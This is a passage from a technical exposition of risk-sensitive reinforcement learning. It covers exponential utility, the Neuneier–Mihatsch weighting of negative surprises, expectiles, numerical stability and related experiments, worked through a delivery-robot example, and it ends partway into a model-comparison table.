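where β is positive, the logarithm is natural and E denotes the average over runs. The result is a certainty equivalent, the sure return that the agent would value as highly as the gamble. If the return is always 6, then C_β is 6 for every β. Sign conventions vary. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) has a parameter λ in place of −β, so there a negative λ means aversion to risk.

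The logarithm and the factor 1/β only convert the result back into points. As *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out, they don't affect which policy is best, so a planner can look for the policy with the lowest average of exp(−βR).

An outcome that is one unit of reward worse gets e^β times the weight, so the effect of a given β depends on the unit. A designer who switches from dollars to cents has to divide β by 100 to keep the same policy.

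### Average minus variance

For small β, the criterion is close to a familiar one. The exponential is approximately

exp(−βR) ≈ 1 − βR + β²R²/2

so its average is about 1 − βE[R] + β²E[R²]/2. Since log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, the logarithm of that average is, up to terms in β²,

−βE[R] + (β²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²)

The last bracket is the variance of the return. Dividing by −β gives

C_β(R) ≈ E[R] − (β/2) Var[R]

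Coraluppi and Marcus give the same approximation for costs, where the variance term has a plus sign.

The approximation can mislead when β is not small. Suppose someone offers the robot's owner a free ticket that pays 100 points or nothing with equal chances. The average is 50 and the variance is 2,500, so at β = 0.1 the approximate value is 50 − (0.1/2) × 2,500 = −75, and the owner would refuse the ticket even though it can't lose them any points. The exact certainty equivalent is 6.93. This error can't occur with exact exponential utility, because exp(−βR) always falls as R rises.

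### The delivery example

For the three actions in the delivery example, the averages of exp(−βR) are

- ledge: 0.95 exp(−10β) + 0.05 exp(20β)
- detour: 0.999 exp(−6β) + 0.001 exp(β)
- stay: 1

The robot chooses the route with the lower number. At β = 0.064, the ledge has 0.6808 and the detour has 0.6815, so the robot takes the ledge. At β = 0.065, the ledge has 0.6794 and the detour has 0.6774, so it takes the detour. The choice switches at about β = 0.0643.

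The robot gives up the detour when 0.999 exp(−6β) + 0.001 exp(β) reaches 1. At that point the first term is negligible (about 10⁻¹⁸), so exp(β) ≈ 1,000 and β ≈ log 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

| β | Ledge | Detour | Stay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 8.50 | 5.99 | 0 | ledge |
| 0.05 | 6.79 | 5.99 | 0 | ledge |
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 5.99 | 0 | detour |
| 1 | −17.00 | 5.26 | 0 | detour |
| 10 | −19.70 | −0.31 | 0 | stay |
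| towards infinity | −20 | −1 | 0 | stay |

The robot takes the detour across a hundredfold range of β, so the operator doesn't need to set β precisely in this problem. The variance approximation puts the first switch at 0.117, nearly twice the true value. It accounts for the ledge's variance of 42.75 but not for the small chance of a return far below the rest, which makes the ledge's returns lopsided.

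### Why a large β leads to the minimax policy

As β approaches 0, the variance term vanishes and the average return remains. The other limit needs a different argument. Let w be the worst return a policy can produce and p its probability. No run returns less than w, so the average of exp(−βR) is at most exp(−βw). The worst outcome alone contributes p exp(−βw), so the average is also at least that much. Taking logarithms and dividing by −β gives

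w ≤ C_β(R) ≤ w + (1/β) log(1/p)

As β grows, the gap on the right shrinks to zero and C_β approaches the worst return. If there are finitely many policies, the best one is a minimax policy once β is large enough. The lemma in Coraluppi and Marcus is somewhat more general because it allows the totals inside the exponential to change with the risk parameter, as long as they converge. This lets them take the same limit in the planning equations. The lemma applies to tasks of fixed length, where the number of possible runs is finite.

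At any finite β, the probability p of a disaster still matters. It enters as log(1/p), which is about 3.0 for the fall and 6.9 for the late parcel. Robust planning turned into minimax planning at these same divergences. *Risk Sensitive MDPs*, a set of lecture notes, shows for average cost that the exponential criterion also describes a game against an adversary who incurs a relative-entropy penalty for changing the probabilities. With boots that cut the chance of a fall to one in a billion, the minimax robot still stayed at the depot, but a robot using exponential utility takes the ledge up to a β of about 0.8.

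The tie in the corridor also disappears. A robot that waits forever is certain to earn 0, while one that keeps moving earns something positive with probability 1, so moving has the higher certainty equivalent at every finite β. At β = 10, the setting at which the delivery robot stays at home, setting off down the corridor has a certainty equivalent of 9.12 points, just below the average of 9.13.

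### Planning backwards from the last step

A planner who minds a bad total usually has to include the running total in the state, as in the earlier case of two deliveries. Exponential utility is an exception because

exp(−β(past + future)) = exp(−β × past) × exp(−β × future)

The past multiplies every option by the same factor and can't change their order. For a task of T steps without discounting, the planner can therefore start at the end, with V_T(s) = 0 in every state, and work backwards:

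Q_t(s,a) = −(1/β) log Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp(−β[r(s,a,s′) + V_{t+1}(s′)])

V_t(s) = maxₐ Q_t(s,a)

With exponential utility, value iteration works as usual, except that the certainty equivalent replaces the average. The resulting policy is also optimal for every shorter task that starts partway through. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* notes that this is not generally true of other risk measures. For tasks without an end, Howard and Matheson developed a policy iteration method that finds the stationary policy with the highest certainty equivalent per step.

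Because exponential utility ignores the past, it can make the robot too cautious over many trips. For independent trips without discounting, the certainty equivalents add up, so the robot makes the same choice whether it has one trip ahead of it or a hundred. At β = 0.1, the certainty equivalent of a hundred trips is 330 points along the ledge and 599 by the detour, so the robot takes the detour. Yet the ledge's total averages 850 and falls below 330 less than once in a billion series. The criterion doesn't account for good and bad luck cancelling over many trips. A β that is reasonably cautious for a single parcel is extreme for the season's total, so the operator should choose β for the whole return. At β = 0.01, the certainty equivalent of a hundred trips along the ledge is about 827 points, and the robot takes the ledge.

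### Why discounting makes the policy change with time

The drift towards less caution under discounting, mentioned at the end of the last section, follows from an identity that holds for any gamble X:

C_β(γX) = γ C_{γβ}(X)

At step t, discounting multiplies all remaining rewards by γᵗ, so the agent acts as if its risk parameter were βγᵗ. Coraluppi and Marcus express this as a relation between value functions at successive steps.

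Suppose the robot makes one delivery per step forever, with γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1. Its effective parameter starts above 0.0643 and falls below it after 44 trips. The best policy is to take the detour for the first 44 trips and the ledge on every later trip, even though the ledge and the parcels stay the same.

Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, had already shown that optimal policies under this criterion need not be stationary. Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, is more critical, saying that the resulting decisions "can be completely irrational". If the robot recalculates before trip 45, treating that trip as step 0, it will choose the detour again and abandon its original plan.

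Whether that is a fault depends on what γ stands for. *Risk Sensitive MDPs* cites the control theorist Peter Whittle on this point. If γ reflects interest on money, a fall next year costs less in today's terms, and an owner who cares about today's value should accept more risk later. If γ only keeps an infinite sum finite, there is no reason for the robot to take more risk later. If γ stands for the chance that the task continues, the designer can model the ending as a transition and drop the discount.

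A planner who wants to keep the criterion unchanged can include time in the state. In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) convert a class of such problems, with exponential utility as a special case, into ordinary decision processes with an extended state.

### Two stationary versions

Another remedy is to move the discount factor. Coraluppi and Marcus compare two formulations from 1975, one by Porteus and one by Eagle. For rewards that depend only on the state and the action, Porteus's equation is

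V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) − (γ/β) log Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp(−βV(s′)) }

and Eagle's is

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) − (1/β) log Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp(−γβV(s′)) }

In both, the agent takes a certainty equivalent of the next state's value, using the same parameter at every step. Value iteration converges as it does for the average return, and the best action in a state doesn't depend on the time. If the fall and the late parcel are states in which the robot incurs its loss, the best choice in the repeated delivery with β = 0.1 is now the detour on every trip.

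Replacing β with γβ in Porteus's equation gives Eagle's exactly, so with γ = 0.99 a designer can switch from one version to the other by changing β by 1%.

However, the agent no longer maximises the expected utility of its total return. Coraluppi and Marcus note that, in general, no utility function of the total return makes these policies optimal. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot gains or loses 10 points two steps from now, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1. Under Porteus's equation, the gamble is worth −3.24 if the toss happens on the first step and −3.51 if it happens on the second. The discounted return is +8.1 or −8.1 with equal chances in both cases, so the expected utility is the same for any utility function of the return. Yet the robot would give up about a quarter of a point to learn the result one step earlier, when it can do nothing with the information.

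For most machines this seems a small drawback if the policy doesn't change over time, and researchers still work with the recursive approach. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) studies how many samples an agent needs from a simulator, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies learning from a fixed dataset.

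### A choice that is worse on both counts

Adjusting β does not always trade average performance against worst-case performance, even though the criterion ranges from the average at one end to the worst case at the other. Coraluppi and Marcus constructed a one-step problem that shows this. Their problem uses costs, so lower is better and the criterion becomes (1/β) log E[exp(β × cost)].

| Action | Possible costs | Average | Worst | Criterion at β = 0.1 |
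|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.0499 |
| 2 | 1.01 with probability 0.98; 0.01 or 2.01 with probability 0.01 each | 1.01 | 2.01 | 1.0110 |
| 3 | 1.02 for certain | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.0200 |

The first action has a value of 10 × log(0.5 + 0.5 exp(0.2)) = 1.0499. The agent takes the second action because it has the lowest value, although the first has both a lower average cost and a lower worst cost. Researchers in this field call the second action a dominated policy.

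The second action is best for every β between about 0.02 and 0.93. As β increases from zero, more caution at first makes the worst case slightly worse, raising the worst cost from 2.00 to 2.01 before it falls to 1.02.

The choice in the example may still be reasonable. The second action cuts the chance of a cost of about 2 from one half to one in a hundred and raises the average cost by 0.01, a trade-off many owners would accept. The exponential criterion takes account of the whole distribution, including how likely the bad outcomes are, which an average and a worst case leave out. But an operator who cares only about those two figures can't rely on β to find good compromises between them. For that purpose, Coraluppi and Marcus propose minimising the average cost under a limit on the worst cost.

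### Learning without a model

Neuneier and Mihatsch objected to exponential utility because no model-free algorithm existed for it, meaning one that learns from experience without transition probabilities. The logarithm causes the difficulty. Ordinary Q-learning averages its targets one at a time. If an agent computes a certainty equivalent from a single sample, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave the plain target, so averaging these targets gives the risk-neutral answer.

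Borkar (2002) soon overcame the objection in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, which gave a counterpart of Q-learning for finite Markov chains and proved that it converges with probability one. *A Learning Algorithm for Risk-Sensitive Cost* extended the approach to linear function approximation and also proved convergence.

Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, treat tasks without discounting in which every policy eventually reaches a final state. Their method rests on the fact that the certainty equivalent of a random quantity X is the number y that minimises the average of

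(1/β)(exp(−β(X − y)) − 1) + (X − y)

Setting the derivative to zero gives E[exp(−β(X − y))] = 1, which rearranges to y = C_β(X). An agent can therefore approach the right value by taking small steps down the slope of this loss, one sample at a time. With δ as the temporal difference, without discounting, the update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η(1 − exp(−βδ))

For the ledge at β = 0.1, the estimate settles at 3.30. A safe crossing then has δ = 6.70 and raises the estimate by 0.488η, while a fall has δ = −23.30 and lowers it by 9.28η. Nineteen safe crossings balance one fall, as in ordinary Q-learning, but at an estimate 5.2 points lower.

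Without a discount factor, the usual proof of convergence fails because errors need not shrink with every pass. Su and colleagues instead use the fact that raising the values of the next states never lowers the updated value. They also require every temporal difference to stay within fixed bounds. If one falls outside them, the algorithm treats β as too large and returns minus infinity.

A certainty equivalent of minus infinity can be correct. In the corridor, with a penalty of one point per step and no discounting, a robot that always moves needs only 10.1 moves on average. Each further failure multiplies the probability of a run by 0.01 and its weight by e^β. Once β reaches log 100, about 4.6, the weights grow at least as fast as the probabilities shrink, so the certainty equivalent is minus infinity.

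Su and colleagues also use their method to maximise the entropic value-at-risk, which takes a level α between 0 and 1 and finds β itself:

EVaR_α(R) = sup over β > 0 of [ C_β(R) + (1/β) log α ]

A smaller α makes the agent more cautious. At α = 0.05, the detour is worth 2.26 points (with β close to 1), staying is worth 0 and the ledge is worth −20, so the robot takes the detour. The agent learns a table for each of several values of β and keeps the policy with the highest result.

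In tests on two small problems, a grid with a cliff and a gambling game, the learned values at α = 0.2 matched an exact solution after about 20,000 samples. But the policy reported for α = 0.6 on the grid can't be optimal. Over 48,000 simulated runs, it averaged −0.074, while the more cautious policy for α = 0.2 averaged 1.92, with all returns between 0 and 2. The entropic value-at-risk can't exceed the average, so the policy for α = 0.6 scores below zero at its own level, where the policy for α = 0.2 would score well above zero. Either the learning had not finished or the figures contain an error.

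### Numbers too large for the computer

Standard double-precision arithmetic can't hold numbers above about e⁷⁰⁹. At β = 1, exp(−βR) exceeds that limit when the return R is −710. When the return is +750, exp(−βR) is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, so actions with returns that high or higher all look the same.

The remedy is to factor out the largest term before taking exponentials, a technique known as log-sum-exp. To compute log(e^A + e^B), with A the larger, the program uses

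A + log(1 + e^(B − A))

Factoring out the largest exponent leaves exponents that are never positive, so their exponentials can't overflow. Suppose the ledge pays 1,000 with probability 0.95 or −2,000 with probability 0.05, and β = 1. A direct calculation needs e²⁰⁰⁰ and fails. The two exponents are log 0.95 − 1,000 ≈ −1,000.05 and log 0.05 + 2,000 ≈ 1,997.00. The first term is negligible, so the logarithm of the sum is about 1,997.00 and the certainty equivalent is about −1,997.00.

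Pereira Neto (2023), in *Risk Sensitivity with Exponential Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the technique from value iteration to Q-learning. The agent there averages exponentials directly:

exp(−βQ_new) = (1 − η) exp(−βQ_old) + η exp(−β × target)

With discounting, the target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), which puts γ inside the exponential, as Eagle did. The right-hand side has only two terms, so log-sum-exp applies directly.

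Pereira Neto proves that this rule and the one based on temporal differences converge to the same values, but they behave very differently during learning. Suppose β = 1, η = 0.1 and the estimate for the ledge is 8 when the robot first falls. Averaging exponentials lowers the estimate to −17.7. The temporal-difference rule subtracts 0.1 × e²⁸, or about 140 billion points, from it. The first rule always gives a result between the old estimate and the target, but the second has no such bound.

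Pereira Neto's experiments are consistent with this. An agent could cross a river that might sweep it towards a waterfall, or walk round by a bridge. With a reward of −1 per step, only the temporal-difference rule overflowed. With −100 per step, Q-learning with averaged exponentials overflowed too once β exceeded 0.2, but Q-learning with log-sum-exp found a route to the goal at every setting tried, up to β = 1.5. Cutting off extreme temporal differences worked less well. It stopped the overflows in Q-learning at −1 per step, but caused underflow errors and often left the agent without a route to the goal.

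Log-sum-exp fixes the arithmetic, but the estimate can still be wrong if rare outcomes are missing from the data. At β = 1, more than half of the detour's average exponential comes from the late parcel, which has a probability of 0.001. A robot has a 37% chance of seeing no late parcels in 1,000 trips, and until it sees one, it values the detour at 6 instead of 5.26. The same missing data causes an error of only 0.007 in the ordinary average.

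Large problems make this worse, because an agent with a neural network learns from noisy samples throughout. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, applied exponential criteria to policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, to try to make the policies robust to changes in the environment. But according to Granados and Pacheco, in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, the updates in such methods have been high-variance and numerically unstable, which has confined model-free learning with this criterion to simple tasks and tabular settings.

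## Weighting negative surprises: the method of Neuneier and Mihatsch

Exponential utility is hard to learn because updates can grow exponentially with the size of a bad surprise. Neuneier and Mihatsch keep the update proportional to the surprise. Their agent multiplies the ordinary temporal difference by one constant if it is negative and by a smaller constant if it is positive. They compare this to how a pessimistic person learns, giving extra weight to experiences that turn out worse than expected. They published the method in 1998 and followed it in 2002 with a fuller account that most later work cites.

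### The update rule and its equation

The agent updates its estimate according to the sign of the temporal difference δ:

- if δ is positive, Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η(1 − κ)δ
- if δ is negative, Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η(1 + κ)δ

At κ = 0 the method is Q-learning. At κ = 0.5 the two factors are 0.5 and 1.5, so a negative surprise moves the estimate three times as far as a positive surprise of the same size. A negative κ gives positive surprises more weight and makes the agent seek risk.

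At κ = 1 the agent ignores positive surprises and doubles negative ones. If η is also one half, a negative surprise moves the estimate all the way down to the target, and the update rule is exactly Heger's Q̂-learning.

The estimates settle where the weighted differences average zero for every state and action:

Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) w(δ) δ = 0

Here w(δ) is 1 − κ for a positive δ and 1 + κ for a negative one. This equation replaces the Bellman optimality equation, which it matches at κ = 0. As κ approaches 1, the weight on positive differences goes to zero, so the negative differences must shrink to zero, and Q(s,a) approaches the lowest possible target, as in the minimax equation.

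At κ = 1, the equation no longer has a unique solution. A value of −50 for the ledge also satisfies it, because every difference is then positive and has a weight of zero. The same problem forces Q̂-learning to start from optimistic estimates. Neuneier and Mihatsch therefore define their equation for κ strictly between −1 and 1.

### The delivery example

For the ledge, the value Q has to balance safe crossings against falls:

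(1 − κ) × 0.95 × (10 − Q) = (1 + κ) × 0.05 × (Q + 20)

Solving for Q, and doing the same for the detour, gives

- ledge: (8.5 − 10.5κ) / (1 − 0.9κ)
- detour: (5.993 − 5.995κ) / (1 − 0.998κ)
- stay: 0

| κ | Ledge | Detour | Stay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.50 | 5.99 | 0 | ledge |
| 0.2 | 7.80 | 5.99 | 0 | ledge |
| 0.5 | 5.91 | 5.98 | 0 | detour |
| 0.9 | −5.00 | 5.87 | 0 | detour |
| 0.99 | −17.39 | 4.84 | 0 | detour |
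| 0.9999 | −19.97 | −0.67 | 0 | stay |
| towards 1 | −20 | −1 | 0 | stay |

The robot switches from the ledge to the detour at κ ≈ 0.492 and stays at the depot only above κ ≈ 0.9997.

At κ = 0.5, the ledge's estimate settles at 5.91. A safe crossing then raises it by about 2.05η and a fall lowers it by about 38.9η, so nineteen safe crossings again balance one fall. If the estimate is 8 and η is 0.1, a fall lowers it by 4.2, whereas the temporal-difference rule for exponential utility with β = 1 subtracted about 140 billion in the same situation.

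The method also works in the corridor. The robot sets off at any κ below 1, because moving has some chance of progress, while waiting only discounts the value of its current square.

### What κ measures

For a single step, a few lines of algebra give the explicit formula for the influence of κ that Geibel and Wysotzki found missing.

Let X be the target, meaning the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and let q be the value that solves the equation. Write (X − q)⁺ for the amount by which X exceeds q, or zero if it doesn't. The equation then becomes

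(1 − κ) E[(X − q)⁺] = (1 + κ) E[(q − X)⁺]

Dividing both sides by 2 and setting τ = (1 − κ)/2 gives

τ E[(X − q)⁺] = (1 − τ) E[(q − X)⁺]

Statisticians call a number q with this property the expectile of X at level τ. The mean minimises the average squared error, while the expectile minimises a weighted average in which squared errors from outcomes above q have weight τ and those from outcomes below q have weight 1 − τ. When κ = 0, τ is one half and the expectile is the mean. When κ = 0.9, τ is 0.05.

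The level is not a probability, so a level of 0.05 does not mean planning for the worst 5% of trips. At κ = 0.9, the ledge has a value of −5, although no trip produces a return of −5 and a fall carries a penalty of 20.

A more useful reading comes from separating the κ terms in the equation:

q = E[X] − κ E|X − q|

The value is the average target minus κ times the average size of a surprise, so κ is the amount of average return that the agent will give up to reduce its average surprise by one point. At κ = 0.5, the average surprise on the ledge is 5.18 points, and subtracting half of that lowers the value from 8.5 to 5.91. Exponential utility with a small β instead penalizes variance, which grows with the square of a deviation.

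The same value is also an ordinary average under distorted odds. The agent multiplies the odds of every outcome below q by the weight ratio

(1 + κ) / (1 − κ)

and then averages as usual. At κ = 0.5 the ratio is 3, so the odds of a fall go from 1 to 19 up to 3 to 19, or a probability of 0.136. A risk-neutral robot would leave the ledge if it believed that the probability of a fall was above 0.134. In this problem, setting κ to 0.5 therefore has the same effect as overestimating the danger by a factor of 2.7.

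The weight ratio also determines when the robot prefers to stay at home. An action's value is negative if its average loss times the ratio exceeds its average gain. The ledge gains 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points on average and loses 0.05 × 20 = 1, so its value is negative when the ratio is above 9.5. The detour gains 5.994 on average and loses 0.001, so the ratio has to reach 5,994. The second switch comes so close to κ = 1 because the ratio is only 19 at κ = 0.9, 199 at 0.99 and 1,999 at 0.999. A designer may find it easier to choose a ratio and convert it to κ.

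Unlike β, κ doesn't depend on the unit of reward, so a switch from dollars to cents leaves the policy unchanged. Discounting also multiplies all later rewards by a common factor, so the policy is stationary and the agent doesn't become bolder as the run goes on.

Beggs (2021), in *Reference Points and Learning*, interprets the rule in economic terms. In his model, an agent compares each outcome with its current estimate, which serves as a reference point, and responds unequally to gains and losses. He shows that this agent comes to value each state as the current reward plus a generalized certainty equivalent of the discounted future. Economists call preferences of this form recursive and often justify them by axioms, but here they result from a simple way of learning. One of his examples is the economist Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to results below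 the certainty equivalent. When utility equals the amount of money, this theory gives the same expectile as the κ rule.

In tasks with several steps, "recursive" means that the agent takes an expectile of the next state's value at each step rather than one expectile of the whole return. Its caution can therefore build up over a long run.

### Convergence and its speed

Neuneier and Mihatsch prove their results by way of a planning method for known transition probabilities. In each pass, the planner adds to every entry of the table η times its average weighted difference. The distance between any two tables then shrinks by at least the factor

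1 − η(1 − |κ|)(1 − γ)

This factor is below 1, so repeated passes converge to a single solution. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, the factor is 0.95 at κ = 0 and 0.995 at κ = 0.9. Reducing an error to a tenth of its size takes up to 45 passes in the risk-neutral case and up to 460 in the cautious one.

Neuneier and Mihatsch suggest a larger step size as a partial remedy, but it can be increased only a little. Their lemma allows any η between 0 and 1, and this range is too wide. With κ, γ and η all at 0.9, a single pass can more than double the distance between two tables. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result with a stricter condition, which for the κ rule means that η must not exceed 1/(1 + |κ|). At κ = 0.9 the limit is 0.526, only slightly above the 0.5 in the example.

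A planner who knows the probabilities can avoid the slowdown by computing the expectile exactly for each state and action instead of taking a small step towards it. Shen and colleagues give a lemma from their earlier work showing that each such pass shrinks the error by a factor of γ, whatever the attitude to risk. With γ = 0.9, the tenfold reduction takes at most 22 passes, even at κ = 0.99.

A learning agent sees only one next state at a time, and at a high κ it raises its estimates very slowly. At κ = 0.999, a safe crossing raises the ledge's estimate by a thousandth as much as in Q-learning, so an estimate that starts too low takes a long time to correct.

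With a table of values, the agent converges with probability one under the same conditions as Q-learning. Neuneier and Mihatsch extend this guarantee to approximations that represent values as weighted sums of fixed features, but only for problems where the sole decision is when to stop. They give no guarantee for neural networks.

### Two bounds on the loss

Neuneier and Mihatsch also bound how much a policy learned with a positive κ can lose by each of the two extreme standards. Both bounds depend on the gap between the best average return and the best worst-case return after the same first action. Let G be the largest such gap for any state and action. Then

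loss in average return ≤ 2κ × γ/(1 − γ) × G

loss in worst-case return ≤ (1 − κ)/(2κ) × γ/(1 − γ) × G/p

where p is the smallest probability, for any state and action, of the transition that the learned values rank as the worst.

The first bound follows from the formula for how far the agent's value falls short of an ordinary average. At each step the shortfall is κ times the average surprise, which is at most 2G, so the discounted shortfalls add up to at most 2κG/(1 − γ). The policy's true average return is never lower than the agent's cautious value for it, so the same limit applies to the loss. The extra γ appears because the first action is fixed and mistakes can only begin one step later.

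The 1998 paper states both inequalities separately for each state and action, but the first can fail in that form. Suppose that the robot takes one certain step to a place where it can choose between the ledge and a guaranteed 6 points, with γ = 0.4 and κ = 0.5. It chooses the 6 points. Its loss from the starting state then equals the gap at that state, but the inequality limits the loss to two thirds of that gap. The bound holds if it uses the largest gap in the problem, which is the gap for the ledge.

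Both bounds are very loose. Suppose the robot makes one delivery per step forever, with γ = 0.9. The ledge is worth 85 points on average, and the detour is worth 59.93. The largest gap is 105 points, because a robot that starts with the ledge can expect 85 at best, but may fall and then stay at the depot with −20. At κ = 0.5, the robot always takes the detour.

| κ = 0.5 | Actual loss after the first action | Bound |
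|---|---|---|
| Average return | 22.6 | 945 |
| Worst-case return | 9 | 472,500 |

The loss in average return cannot exceed the gap of 105, because even the most cautious policy earns at least the best worst-case return. With γ = 0.9, the bound is below 105 only for κ below 0.056, where the robot still takes the ledge and loses nothing. The other bound is even larger because it divides by the 0.001 probability of a late parcel. A robot that fell on every trip would have a return of −200, so a limit of 472,500 on the loss does not help a designer.

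The bounds establish that the policy's average return approaches the best possible average as κ goes to 0, and that its worst-case return approaches the best possible worst case as κ goes to 1. A designer has to simulate the policy to find out how much average return it loses at an intermediate value such as κ = 0.5.

### An artificial stock market

Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the method on an investor who decides at each step whether to hold cash or a single stock. The stock price is artificial and ranges from 1 to 2. It tends to rise, but the higher it gets, the more likely a sudden drop becomes. The state is the price and the investor's current holding. Stock earns the relative change in price, while cash earns nothing. Moving from cash into stock has a fixed and a variable cost.

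The agent learned from 2,000 price points. In each trial it picked a price and a holding at random and updated its table with the κ rule. The resulting policies became steadily more cautious:

| κ | Policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | risk-neutral |
| 0.3 | more cautious about buying, but unchanged for an investor who already holds stock |
| 0.5 | more cautious still |
| 0.8 | also more cautious about keeping stock |
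| 0.9 | chooses stock in only 5 cases |
| 1 | never invests |

Buying becomes less attractive before holding does because of the transaction cost. An investor in cash must pay it to buy, which reduces every possible gain and deepens every possible loss, so a lower weight ratio is enough to rule out the purchase. At κ = 1 the investor never buys, because the price always has some chance of falling. Neuneier and Mihatsch call this policy useless in practice.

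They then chose a starting state in which a sudden drop was very likely and simulated 10,000 runs for each of three policies, with κ at 0, 0.2 and 0.4. They plotted the quantiles of the returns for the cautious policies against those for the risk-neutral one. A higher κ led to fewer losses but did not significantly change the distribution of gains. They contrast this with a penalty on variance, which also counts unusually good returns as risk.

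The experiment shows that the rule works as intended, at least in a small problem with a table of values. It is weaker evidence that caution lowers average returns only slightly, because the starting state favours the cautious investor, who can probably hold cash during the drop and buy afterwards at a lower price. The paper also gives no average returns for the three policies, and it includes no simulations of policies with κ above 0.4, where they begin to avoid stock more widely.

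The price in this market is also an unusually useful signal of a coming crash, so an agent that sees it can learn when to be careful. If crashes came without warning, every state would look equally dangerous, and a higher κ could only make the investor hold less stock overall. The training data and test runs also came from the same transition probabilities, whereas real markets change over time.

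### Curves instead of two constants

The κ rule treats all negative surprises alike, so a loss of 20 points below expectation counts exactly twenty times as much as a loss of one. Shen and colleagues replace the two constants with a curve u, which gives the update

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[u(δ) − x₀]

where x₀ is a fixed reference level, often zero. The estimates settle where the average of u(δ) equals x₀. The κ rule corresponds to a curve made of two straight lines that meet at zero. Shen and colleagues prove convergence for any continuous curve that always rises, with a slope that stays between two positive limits.

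Exponential utility belongs to the same family. Setting u(δ) = 1 − exp(−βδ) and x₀ = 0 gives the update that Su and colleagues later used. The slope of this utility has no upper limit, but when rewards are bounded, the temporal differences at the solution stay within a bounded range. Shen and colleagues therefore replace the curve with straight lines outside that range, which leaves the solution unchanged and lets the proof apply again.

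Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, object that the κ rule, which they call a heuristic, has no formal link to exponential utility. They also repeat the complaint that exponential utility has no model-free rule for general distributions, although Borkar's algorithm had already answered it for finite problems. Their own rule has a different advantage, which is that its weights can't explode. With β positive for risk aversion, as before, it is

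Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η × 2/(1 + exp(βδ)) × δ

(Their β has the opposite sign.) The weight is 1 for a tiny surprise, approaches 2 for a large negative one and approaches 0 for a large positive one. In terms of the older rule, the agent uses a κ that grows with the size of the surprise:

κ = tanh(β|δ|/2)

Delétang and colleagues prove that if the target is normally distributed, the average update is zero exactly at the exponential certainty equivalent. To show that an agent learning from single samples converges, they would need an inequality that they conjecture but do not prove. In a test with 4,000 samples, the estimates settled near the right value for normal data. For data spread evenly between −2 and 2, the estimates missed the right value but still moved in the right direction as β changed.

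The returns in the delivery example are far from normal, and the error is large. At β = 0.1 the rule gives the ledge a value of about 6.9 points, while the exact certainty equivalent is 3.30. The robot therefore takes the ledge, although exponential utility favours the detour. It switches to the detour only when β reaches about 0.17, instead of 0.064 under exponential utility.

Because the weight on good surprises vanishes as they grow, increasing a reward can make the agent value an action less. Suppose that β = 1 and an action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chances. The rule assigns it a value of about 0.45. If the larger reward rises to 10, the value falls to about 0.001, because the agent almost ignores such a large good surprise. Caution doesn't explain preferring a smaller reward at the same odds. Delétang and colleagues suggest a minimum weight to fix slow learning, and this would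 also limit the problem. The κ rule avoids it entirely, because its weight on good surprises doesn't depend on their size.

Delétang and colleagues trained five neural-network agents to reach a reward on a grid that contained water. Half the time, a wind pushed the agents in a random direction. They gained one point for reaching the reward and lost one point for each step in the water. Over 1,000 test runs, the risk-neutral agent had the highest average return, and the more risk-averse an agent was, the less time it spent in the water. The most risk-averse agent took the longest route and sometimes failed to reach the reward within the limit of 25 steps.

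A second experiment offered a choice between a fixed payment and a normally distributed one. The risk-averse agents gave up some average reward for the fixed payment, as expected. But over a wide range of payments they chose almost at random, in a way that seemed to depend only on the risky option. Delétang and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

### Tests on people

Psychologists and neuroscientists usually write the κ rule with two learning rates, η₊ for positive surprises and η₋ for negative ones. The two versions are equivalent, with

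κ = (η₋ − η₊) / (η₋ + η₊)

A researcher can therefore fit the two rates to a person's choices and calculate κ from them. Suppose a person chooses between 20 cents for certain and an even chance of 0 or 40 cents. Under the κ rule, the gamble is worth 20(1 − κ) cents, so the certain payment is worth more whenever κ is positive.

Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, studied such choices by scanning people's brains while they learned about options by trial and error, focusing on two options with the same average reward. They compared three explanations for sensitivity to risk: the brain learns plain averages of rewards, it learns averages of rewards already converted into subjective utilities, or it weights positive and negative surprises differently. According to Beggs, the model with unequal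 weights fitted the data best. Shen and colleagues add that the surprises in this model matched activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards.

Shen and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 30 healthy young adults. Each played 80 rounds of an investment game, deciding three times per round whether to invest 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros in an imaginary stock. The amounts also determined which of seven states came next. Consistently high investments led to a path with an average return of 90 per round, and consistently low ones to a path that lost 9.75. Seventeen people mostly followed the high path, six followed the low path, and seven had no clear preference.

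The researchers fitted three models to the choices: ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning with a curve applied to the rewards, and Q-learning with a curve applied to the temporal differences. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter and is lower for a better model.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Score relative to Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 3 | 0 |
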